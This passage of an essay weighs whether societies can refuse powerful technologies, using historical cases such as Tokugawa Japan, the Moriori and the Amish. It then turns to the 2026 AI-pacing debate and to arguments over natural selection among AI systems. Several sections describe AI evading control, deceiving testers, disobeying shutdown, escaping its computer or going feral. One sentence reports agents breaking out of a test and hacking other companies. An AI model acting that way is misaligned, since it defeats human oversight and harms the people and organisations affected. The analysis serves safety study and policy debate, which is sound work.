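The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a more hopeful argument, which Tomasik discusses. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whether selfishly or not, has a motive to survive and gather resources first, so selection favours patience over selfishness, and a patient altruist can compete as hard as anyone. Tomasik accepts that altruism may survive as a minority value, but he expects selection to remove much of the kindness that people show on impulse. He also doubts that altruists would gain ground, since companies and armies plan ahead too, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has reason to be patient. Patience helps altruists only if the competition ends or becomes safe to ignore. Otherwise they have to go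 on competing forever. Bostrom feared something similar when he wrote that some eudaemonic minds might survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

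## Whether a society can refuse a powerful technology and survive

Bostrom and Assadi both doubt that one country can hold back for long while its rivals go ahead. Vinge (1993) gave an early and blunt version of that doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat from them and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law or custom against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

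Vinge expected milder restrictions to fail for the same reason. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so people in competition would favour the more dangerous one.

### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000), Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He considered whether people could flee into space, but that would leave most of them behind. He also considered defences, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but thought they would be about as dangerous as the threats, since an immune system can attack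 the body it protects.

Joy modelled his proposal on the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. In Joy's account, the Americans realised that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy for others to copy, so the country would be safer not inventing them. He admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but companies all over the world would be developing the new technologies for sale. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to those companies, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

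The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The United States had given up a weapon that its main rival kept, yet it came to no obvious harm, since it still had nuclear weapons and biological weapons are hard to aim. A country can apparently refuse a technology even when its rival cheats, as long as the technology adds little to the power each side already has, but few people expect advanced AI to add so little.

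In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He argued that nanotechnology comes from many industries making things smaller, so it can't be cancelled like a single project, and that banning it would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. The philosopher Max More also called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

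Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's proposed rule against devices that can copy themselves in the wild. He estimated that computer viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good, and he took some comfort from that. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything that could kill on a large scale. That may be right, but people learned to fight computer viruses through many small attacks, and they might not get the same chance with a lethal replicator.

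One claim is that a ban will not keep a technology out of the world. Another is that those who obey the ban will lose their place to those who don't. The first can be true without the second. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi thinks this probably makes their economies less competitive, but no country has been conquered because of it. The second claim is the one that matters for survival, and there is a lot of historical evidence about it.

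### Farming in Europe

Archaeologists argued for decades over whether farming spread across Europe because farmers moved or because foragers learned to farm. Pots and seeds look much the same either way, but ancient DNA can help settle the question by showing whether the farmers' genes spread along with farming.

Farming spread through most of Europe as farmers migrated. The first farmers of central Europe descended almost entirely from people who had farmed in Anatolia and around the Aegean, and got less than a tenth of their ancestry from local foragers. *Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers* (Lipson et al., 2017) followed the populations of Hungary, Germany and Spain over several thousand years and found that farmers kept mixing with nearby foragers. By about 4000 BC, roughly a fifth of farmers' ancestry in many places came from foragers.

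Britain is a more extreme case. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace et al., 2019) compared the DNA of 6 foragers and 67 early farmers. About three quarters of the farmers' ancestry was Aegean. The rest came from foragers, mostly those the farmers' ancestors had met on the continent. Britain's own foragers left almost no genetic trace, except in a few people from western Scotland.

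We can't infer from these percentages how the foragers disappeared. Suppose 500 farmers and 500 foragers live in the same region. If the farmers double in number in each of four generations while the foragers stay at 500, there will be 8,000 farmers. If all the foragers then marry into the farming villages, forager ancestry will be only about 6%, without any killing. Disease or massacre could produce the same figure. So ancient DNA shows that farmers overwhelmingly outnumbered foragers, which is replacement in the sense used here, but not how many foragers died as a result.

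A society can have a long time to react to a new technology and still be largely replaced if it sees no reason to change. Denmark's foragers lived within reach of farmers to the south for more than a thousand years and got stone axes from them, but kept hunting and fishing on a rich coast. Farming arrived about 5,900 years ago. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft et al., 2024) found that it came with new people, and that the foragers contributed little to the later population.

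Foragers in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse did much better. They took up livestock and cereals gradually. *Long-term hunter-gatherer continuity in the Rhine-Meuse region* (Olalde et al., 2025) found that people there still had about 50% forager ancestry some 3,000 years after it had dropped sharply in most of Europe. Their farming ancestry seems to have come largely from women who married in. The foragers seem to have adapted by copying farmers, perhaps because the wetlands suited a mixture of farming and foraging and didn't attract people who only farmed.

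Farmers were also replaced. Around 2500 BC, people who used distinctive bell-shaped pots began to arrive in Britain. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (Olalde et al., 2018) found that within a few hundred years about 90% of Britain's ancestry came from these newcomers. Britain's earlier inhabitants already farmed, so a refusal to farm cannot explain their replacement. The same study found very little migration between Iberia and central Europe, so the pots and the customs that went with them spread there by copying instead.

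### Guns in Japan

People who think a society can give up a powerful technology usually cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies used them in great numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the country then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Perrin thought this was possible because Japan was hard to invade, it had a large warrior class that disliked guns, and swords had a symbolic value that guns lacked. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can choose to return to an older technology.

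Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gun-making and licensed ownership, but they and the regional lords kept their arsenals. Farmers also had guns, which Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, describes as ordinary farm tools for keeping boar and deer off their crops. Japan did mostly give up war. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, the country fought no large war for over two hundred years, so it had little reason to improve its weapons.

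The shoguns had already won the competition inside Japan, so no domestic rival could punish them for letting their weapons fall behind. The sea and a lack of foreign interest protected them from everyone else. In the terms of Assadi's model, they had something close to a government of their whole world and a strong defensive advantage, but that advantage lasted only until foreigners had steamships.

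The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steam warships in 1853, and the shogunate signed a treaty the next year. A few people had already started to prepare. Engineers in the domain of Saga had used a Dutch manual on casting cannon to build a furnace in 1850, and were making iron guns soon afterwards. In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, and its leaders responded by buying British weapons and ships. Satsuma and its allies overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, and Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

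Japan fell behind for two centuries and caught up in about fifty years. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that refusal is fatal, but Japan had several advantages. It already had skilled metalworkers, widespread literacy and a working tax system. The Western powers were more interested in trading with Japan than in settling there, and they were willing to sell it weapons. Those powers still forced treaties on Japan that restricted its control over its tariffs until 1911.

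Japan survived by ending many of the samurai's privileges. In 1876 the government ended their hereditary incomes and forbade them to wear swords in public. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them. Most samurai families adapted by working as officials, teachers, policemen or businessmen, but their old way of life ended.

### Muskets in New Zealand and the Chatham Islands

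In New Zealand, some groups got muskets years before their neighbours. The weapons did little at first for the Ngāpuhi people of the far north. In about 1807 another tribe, Ngāti Whātua, ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi war party that had a few muskets. But in 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from England and Sydney with several hundred, and he led devastating attacks on tribes to the south that had few or none.

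The tribes that suffered these attacks had some years to respond, and most did by growing food and preparing flax to trade for muskets, sometimes giving a ton of flax for a single gun. By the 1830s muskets had spread so widely that nobody had much of an advantage, and the fighting died down. Estimates of the dead run to 20,000 or more, in a population of perhaps 100,000. The survivors had adopted muskets, but too late to save many of their relatives, and whole communities had to flee their land.

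Muskets were only part of the cause. In *Taua* (2003), the historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars grew out of older quarrels and customs of revenge, and would have happened in some form without guns. Potatoes also mattered because they helped feed war parties on long journeys. The advantage came from a combination of weapons, food and reasons to fight, so a tribe that only counted muskets could have badly misjudged the danger.

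The Moriori had no time to copy other societies' technology. They lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, where their ancestors had settled around 1500. Their law, which they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku, forbade killing. People could fight over a dispute with sticks, but they had to stop when someone drew blood. The law worked well for centuries on small islands with no outside enemies.

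In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, reached the islands on a European ship they had seized. They had muskets and had left their homeland partly because of stronger rivals. Some of the younger Moriori wanted to fight, but a council decided to keep Nunuku's law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, disease, hard labour and despair had reduced the number of Moriori to 101.

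The Moriori are often cited as an example of what happens to pacifists, and their decision not to fight probably did make the conquest easier. But they had no firearms, and it isn't clear that fighting would have saved them. Their pacifist law was safe to keep while they were isolated, and one ship was enough to end that isolation. The Moriori partly survived through mixing with other peoples, and many people today have Moriori ancestors and are reviving the culture. But by any reasonable standard, the Moriori of 1835 were replaced.

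### How often groups die out

People may remember these cases because they are dramatic. Estimating how fast competition between small societies usually works requires figures for ordinary groups, including those to which little happened. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected such figures for *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* from anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea, where small groups fought often and no state stopped them.

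The share of groups that disappeared in a 25-year generation ranged from about 2% to 31%, depending on the region. Extinction here means the end of the group as a unit. When a group lost a war, most of its members usually survived, took refuge with relatives and friends in other groups, and adapted to their hosts' customs.

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that this process would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single custom that helps groups compete. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 10% of the groups without the custom break up each generation, groups with the custom never do, and both kinds refill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. The custom spreads from 10% of groups to 90% in about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. If 20% break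 up each generation instead, it takes about 500 years.

These rates are far too slow to explain how Māori tribes all acquired muskets within a few decades, or how Japan acquired a modern army. In both cases, people copied the winners because they had seen what happened to others or feared it would happen to them. The threat of replacement can therefore spread a technology much faster than replacement itself. A society may also give up its refusal without being attacked, as Bostrom suggested.

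*On Technological Determinism* (Dafoe, 2015) develops this into a general account of when people can choose their technology. Scholars who study one invention closely tend to find that choices and accidents shaped it, while those who study whole continents over centuries see useful technologies prevail. Dafoe, a political scientist, argues that both can be right at their own scale. Small groups can choose for a while, but military and economic competition limits which choices last, a mechanism he calls "military–economic adaptationism".

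On this account, Tokugawa Japan's long neglect of its weapons was a real choice, and 1853 shows how competition eventually limited it. But the theory is about which technologies spread, so it would hold equally well if every Japanese person had died in 1863 and foreigners had taken their place. For people whose society is considering refusing a technology, whether they would survive or be replaced is most of what matters.

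### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish appear to contradict the idea that a society must adopt powerful technology to survive. North America had about 5,000 Amish in 1900. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 410,000 in 2025. Their population doubled about every 20 years, although they mostly refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid.

The Amish refuse technology selectively. Each local congregation decides what to allow, based mainly on what a device would do to family and community life. Many Amish won't have a telephone in the house but will share one in a hut at the end of the lane. Their workshops often run modern tools on compressed air. This resembles the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended, although the Amish have different dangers in mind.

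Amish growth depends on both large families and children joining the church. About 85% or more of Amish children join. If a couple has six children and five join, the community grows about two and a half times in a generation. If fewer than two of the six joined, it would shrink despite its high birth rate, as with the farmers whose children went back to foraging.

The Hutterites buy the latest tractors but limit television and the internet, and they live in colonies that own nearly everything in common. About 400 of the Hutterites who reached the United States in the 1870s settled in colonies, and their descendants now number around 50,000.

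Both groups are pacifists and could not defend their land themselves, so they depend on American and Canadian police, courts and armies. The law also makes allowances for them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state could not force Amish children to attend school past the eighth grade. Congress had already excused self-employed Amish from the social security system. The Amish also rely on their neighbours for customers, hospitals and most of their manufactured goods.

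The Hutterites' earlier history shows what can happen without such protection. Around 1600, perhaps 20,000 of them lived in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic. War, plague and expulsion had left little more than a hundred by the 1770s, when they found refuge in the Russian Empire. The protection was not reliable even in the United States. Two young Hutterites who refused military service died after harsh treatment in prison in 1918, and most of the colonies moved to Canada.

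The Amish who stayed in Europe lost their separate way of life by adapting rather than through conquest. They gradually merged with other Christians, and their last separate congregation joined a Mennonite church in 1937.

The Amish therefore show that a minority can refuse many technologies and flourish within a state that accepts most of them. They don't show that a whole country could do the same, because the Amish rely on the surrounding state for protection. If that state fell far behind its rivals or stopped tolerating the Amish, their high birth rate would not protect them.

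### What decides the outcome

It would be natural to expect groups with more warning to do better, but the cases don't fit that pattern very well.

| Group | Time to react | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers in Denmark | Over 1,000 years | Mostly replaced |
| Foragers on the lower Rhine and Meuse | Over 1,000 years | Copied farming slowly |
| Japan after 1853 | About 10 years before the first bombardments | Copied Western weapons and industry |
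| Māori tribes attacked in the 1820s | A few years, sometimes less | Heavy losses, then copying |
| Moriori | Weeks | Mostly replaced |

Time helps only people who can copy the technology and want to. Muskets were expensive, but a tribe could buy them and learn to use them in a season. Farming is harder to copy than it seems, because it requires seeds, animals, new skills and a willingness to stay in one place. Japan had to copy an entire industrial system, which would have been hopeless without the skills it already had.

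The case against bans rests on the claims that a powerful technology is hard to suppress and that refusing it is dangerous. A technology that is easy to copy is harder to suppress, as Vinge said, but it is also less dangerous to refuse, because a society that changes its mind can catch up. Refusal is riskiest when rivals can easily get the technology and it then gives them a growing lead. Muskets did not help anyone invent better muskets, but Vinge expected superhuman machines to build still more intelligent machines, in which case even a short delay might be impossible to make up. Whether AI behaves this way matters more for the safety of refusing it than any of the historical parallels.

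Isolation worked for centuries in Japan and the Chatham Islands, and then it failed because other people built better ships. A society that relies on distance can't control whether others develop the technology to reach it. Distance also offers little protection against software or competition for customers, which can reach almost any country that trades with the rest of the world.

Legal protection can protect people who live next door to a much stronger group, as the Amish do, but it depends on that group's continued goodwill. Survival also depends on what the stronger group wants. Western countries wanted to trade with Japan, so they needed its people alive, while the settlers on the Chatham Islands wanted the land.

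Refusing a powerful technology leads to displacement only under some conditions. Displacement is most likely when rivals can reach the refusers, want something they have, and can take it before the refusers catch up, and when no stronger power stops them. Even then, refusers have more often changed their way of life than died out as a people, although there have been terrible exceptions.

### Slowing down together

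Rivals could avoid the problem by holding back at the same time. This is the strong coordination in Assadi's model, and AI companies and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether it was possible.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. The signatories warned that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

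Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Even if two companies would both rather develop AI slowly than race, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing lets a company take the lead if its rival slows down and keep up if its rival races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. Vinge makes the same argument about bans by countries.

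Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of that argument. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why they needed the government's permission. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fears about AI were becoming a panic. Sacks is right that no law stops a company from pausing. OpenAI did pause its training in July, after its agents broke out of a test and hacked into at least two other companies.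 But a company that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know that its rivals will slow down too.

Companies may face a legal obstacle to giving one another that assurance. Competition law forbids many kinds of agreement between rivals, because rivals often use them to raise prices. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. This complicates a request from state legislators, who called in a September letter for all the leading companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

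In November, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the overall pace. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the most concrete limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, because only a law can bind every company. But he opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

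His limit on self-improvement targets the situation where a company that falls slightly behind would find it hardest to catch up. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a lead can grow quickly, so each company risks more by slowing down alone. A rule that weakens this feedback for everyone would also reduce what any one company risks by being careful.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. If a company would otherwise produce such a model every 120 days, and all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 10% and a 90-day wait by about 43%. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with older models.

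In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough for self-improving AI to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. The offer is roughly as small as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company acting alone can hold back only as much as its lead allows.

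Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable concern about any rule that covers everyone, but it applies less to a waiting period for only the most advanced models, which small firms don't make. However, safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones anybody can download and modify, so exempting them would leave part of the danger in place.

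Supporters of pacing have not agreed on what it would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that no one knows what the word means in practice, so opponents can attack proposals nobody has made and supporters can promise benefits that may never appear. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws.

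Agreement between countries is harder still, as the negotiations over autonomous weapons show. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations meeting in Geneva agreed to work on new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final text left open whether the rules would be binding. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as more talks without a firm commitment.

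The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries are those that already have the technology. A country without such weapons gives up little by promising not to use them, but its promise does little to reassure its neighbours if the strongest powers refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China likewise never signed the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries did join, and for many years most of them lost nothing by it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty in 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine.

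## Who does the selecting among today's AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that continuing competition among companies and countries that can't agree to slow down amounts to natural selection among the AI systems they build, and that this selection will favour systems that spread at people's expense. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The paper began a dispute that reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Both sides accept that selection acts on AI in some sense but disagree about who or what does the selecting.

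### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks starts with Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them, and because a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than any one alone. New systems will resemble old ones, since developers copy and modify what worked. Even a model trained from scratch reuses successful designs and data. Some systems will spread more than others, because people copy the useful ones and drop the rest.

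Hendrycks thinks web browsers already evolve like this. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft released the last version of Explorer in 2022. Explorer died out, but Microsoft survived and adopted Chrome's underlying technology for its newer browser, Edge.

Companies will let AI agents make more and more decisions, because agents are cheaper and faster than staff. Once an agent has gone months without needing correction, checking its work looks like a waste of money. Competition also favors agents with looser rules, because they have more options. An agent whose only rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes something more profitable. Firms that refuse to use such agents lose business to firms that use them. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, perhaps going through many generations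 in an hour, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

How much competition favours unscrupulous agents depends on enforcement. Suppose such an agent raises its owner's yearly profit by 5%, and the owner has a one in 20 chance of getting caught each year. The owner gains on average only if the fine is less than a year's profit. If courts set higher fines, competition favours the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks doesn't think the bad outcome is inevitable either, and proposes better-designed motives for AI, limits on what it can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

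In this argument, Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to an AI that leaves people jobless without knowing what a human is. The definition would also cover a power loom. With a definition this broad, it is easy to show that competition favours selfish AI, but much harder to conclude from this that competition favours AI that lies to people or resists being switched off.

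### AI as a domesticated species

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeds do too. Breeders select by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from mating, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it acts on AI, but then uses examples from the wild to predict its effects.

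Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which makes being Darwinian a matter of degree along several scales. In a typical Darwinian process, copying is accurate but not perfect, variations are small, and each individual inherits from only a few parents. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large leaps, and companies borrow one another's ideas so freely that the lines of descent become tangled. The scale that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People decide which AI systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

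Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case because most of them choose their own mates. How a domesticated species turns out depends on what its breeders want, so it isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition must make AI more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power became much safer while companies competed. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition can reward safety when customers, courts and regulators can see a danger and punish companies for it. A plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, but an AI system may do harm that nobody traces back to it, or harm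 people who never chose to use it.

*The Selfish Machine* acknowledges that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but argues that neither difference would make selection favour selfishness. That may be true, but both differences make it harder for regulators to do for AI what they did for aviation. But if AI systems "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision, Boudry and Friederich expect the same grave danger as Hendrycks does.

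### Selecting for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, which is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral. But they think the example of domestication is falsely reassuring, because people bred animals and plants for traits such as milk or fur, which had little to do with whether people could control them. Selecting AI for intelligence, by contrast, will make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

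The Price equation helps show how this could happen and how breeders might prevent it. Suppose half of all AI systems are strong and half are weak, and customers' preferences give the strong ones a relative fitness of 1.2 and the weak ones 0.8. Suppose also that 70% of the strong systems and 80% of the weak ones always shut down when told to. After one round, the obedient share falls from 75% to 74%, although nobody selected against obedience. Testers could cancel the fall by finding and discarding just over 5% of the disobedient systems. So breeders can easily offset a side effect of this size if they can tell which systems are disobedient.

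Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, doubts that intelligence and disobedience go together. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs are as easy to control as ever. This is a fair point about motives, but a chess program can only choose moves. The danger is greater when customers pay for an ability that a system would also need to evade control. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, could help a system escape from the computer it runs on.

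Boudry published a shorter version of his case in PNAS in July. In their reply, Müller and colleagues added that people can test complex AI only by watching how it behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At that rate, a system used a million times a day could have up to 300 serious failures a day.

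Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. But breeders made mistakes. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A bad AI system could harm far more people than a bad potato before anyone notices, because a company can install it on millions of machines in a day, and because a system that understands it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise.

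### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that some current methods have already begun to shift from breeding towards an ecosystem. Boudry discusses the example he considers their most innovative, a self-improving system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built it to see whether coding agents could rewrite themselves.

The system starts with a single agent that runs on an existing language model. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies its performance records, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent takes a programming test, and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked, so a poor design can still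 lead to a better one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a software bug-fixing test, up from 20% for the original.

Boudry calls this breeding, and the details support him. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and set a rule for picking parents that the agents could not change. The agents also ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. They had to stay capable of making offspring, as any organism does, but the researchers imposed that requirement too.

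Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests used to select agents don't cover safety, self-modification could make a harmful tendency worse from one generation to the next. They also suggest that later versions might change their own rule for choosing parents. The agents would then be doing the selecting, although people would still control the computers.

*The Selfish Machine* points out that AI systems free of human control might plan their own evolution, which would not be blind selection. But a far-sighted AI breeder with no interest in people could be at least as bad for them as blind selection, so this possibility fits neither side's categories very well.

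### Many human breeders

A company gives up control of copying when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then modify the model and share the result. The PNAS paper argues, in passages Boudry quotes, that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may choose versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may choose versions that get past filters.

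Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either. Thousands of breeders with different wishes took dogs in many directions, so a variety of selectors may make it less likely that one dangerous type of AI takes over. He compares breeding a harmful AI on purpose to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from what people want.

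However, users' choices cancel out only where their preferences differ. Suppose a thousand users each adapt a model to their own work. Some prefer long answers and others short ones, so the average length may hardly change. But if nearly all of them keep the versions that refuse fewer requests, refusals will become rarer, even if none of them wanted a model that refuses nothing. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process in farming, in which farmers who kept their best animals changed the whole breed without meaning to.

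Boudry is right that selection by many humans is not the same as blind selection. But it can still produce a result that nobody chose, which is enough for what Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

### Tierra and computer viruses

The biologist Tom Ray's 1990 program Tierra is the classic example of an ecosystem inside a computer. According to *The Artificial Life Lesson*, Ray got the idea as a graduate student in the late 1970s, when someone from MIT's AI laboratory told him that a program could copy itself. He immediately thought of adding mutation.

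Ray built a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. None of the programs was intelligent or intended anything, and Ray set them no task. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Some hosts became resistant, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.

Tierra is good evidence about what can happen once an ecosystem exists, but not about how close today's AI is to one, because Ray supplied everything the programs needed. He wrote the first self-copying program, added the mutations, and designed the machine's language so that a random change often left a program that still worked. An AI agent on the internet would have to find computers, get access to them and keep running while people tried to remove it.

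Boudry prefers computer viruses as a comparison. Virus writers and antivirus makers have fought for decades without a true catastrophe, and he expects much the same with feral AI. But *The Selfish Machine* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection, because they copy themselves without variation. Some scramble their own code to avoid detection, but most real improvements come from the people who write them. The history of viruses is therefore evidence that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but it offers little evidence about software that improves as it spreads.

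### Whether eradication breeds resistance

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI will select most strongly for ways to escape that control. Antibiotics have had this effect on bacteria. If each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies of a rogue program but only half of the copies with a protective change, the ratio of protected to ordinary copies grows 50-fold each time. A protected type that starts as one copy in a million will outnumber the rest after four clean-ups.

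The protected type has to exist first, though. If there are only 10,000 copies of the program, there is about a 1% chance that any of them carries a one-in-a-million change. Three clean-ups in quick succession would then probably remove them all. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody, so control can succeed without being perfect. But smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, which suggests that the conditions are rarely right. This is a reason to act quickly, while the copies are few and similar.

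Boudry largely accepts the warning. He thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through deliberate release, and would then be very hard to eradicate. But he doesn't expect it to end the world, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He also expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

Biology gives only limited support for this optimism. A fungal disease has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians, and a parasite can do enormous damage without killing off its host. Parasites tend to spare hosts they need, but feral AI would need electricity and working computers, so it would depend on people only as long as people supplied them. The obedient hunters would have to be about as capable as their prey and have enough computing power to keep up with it.

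### Deception and what selection acts on

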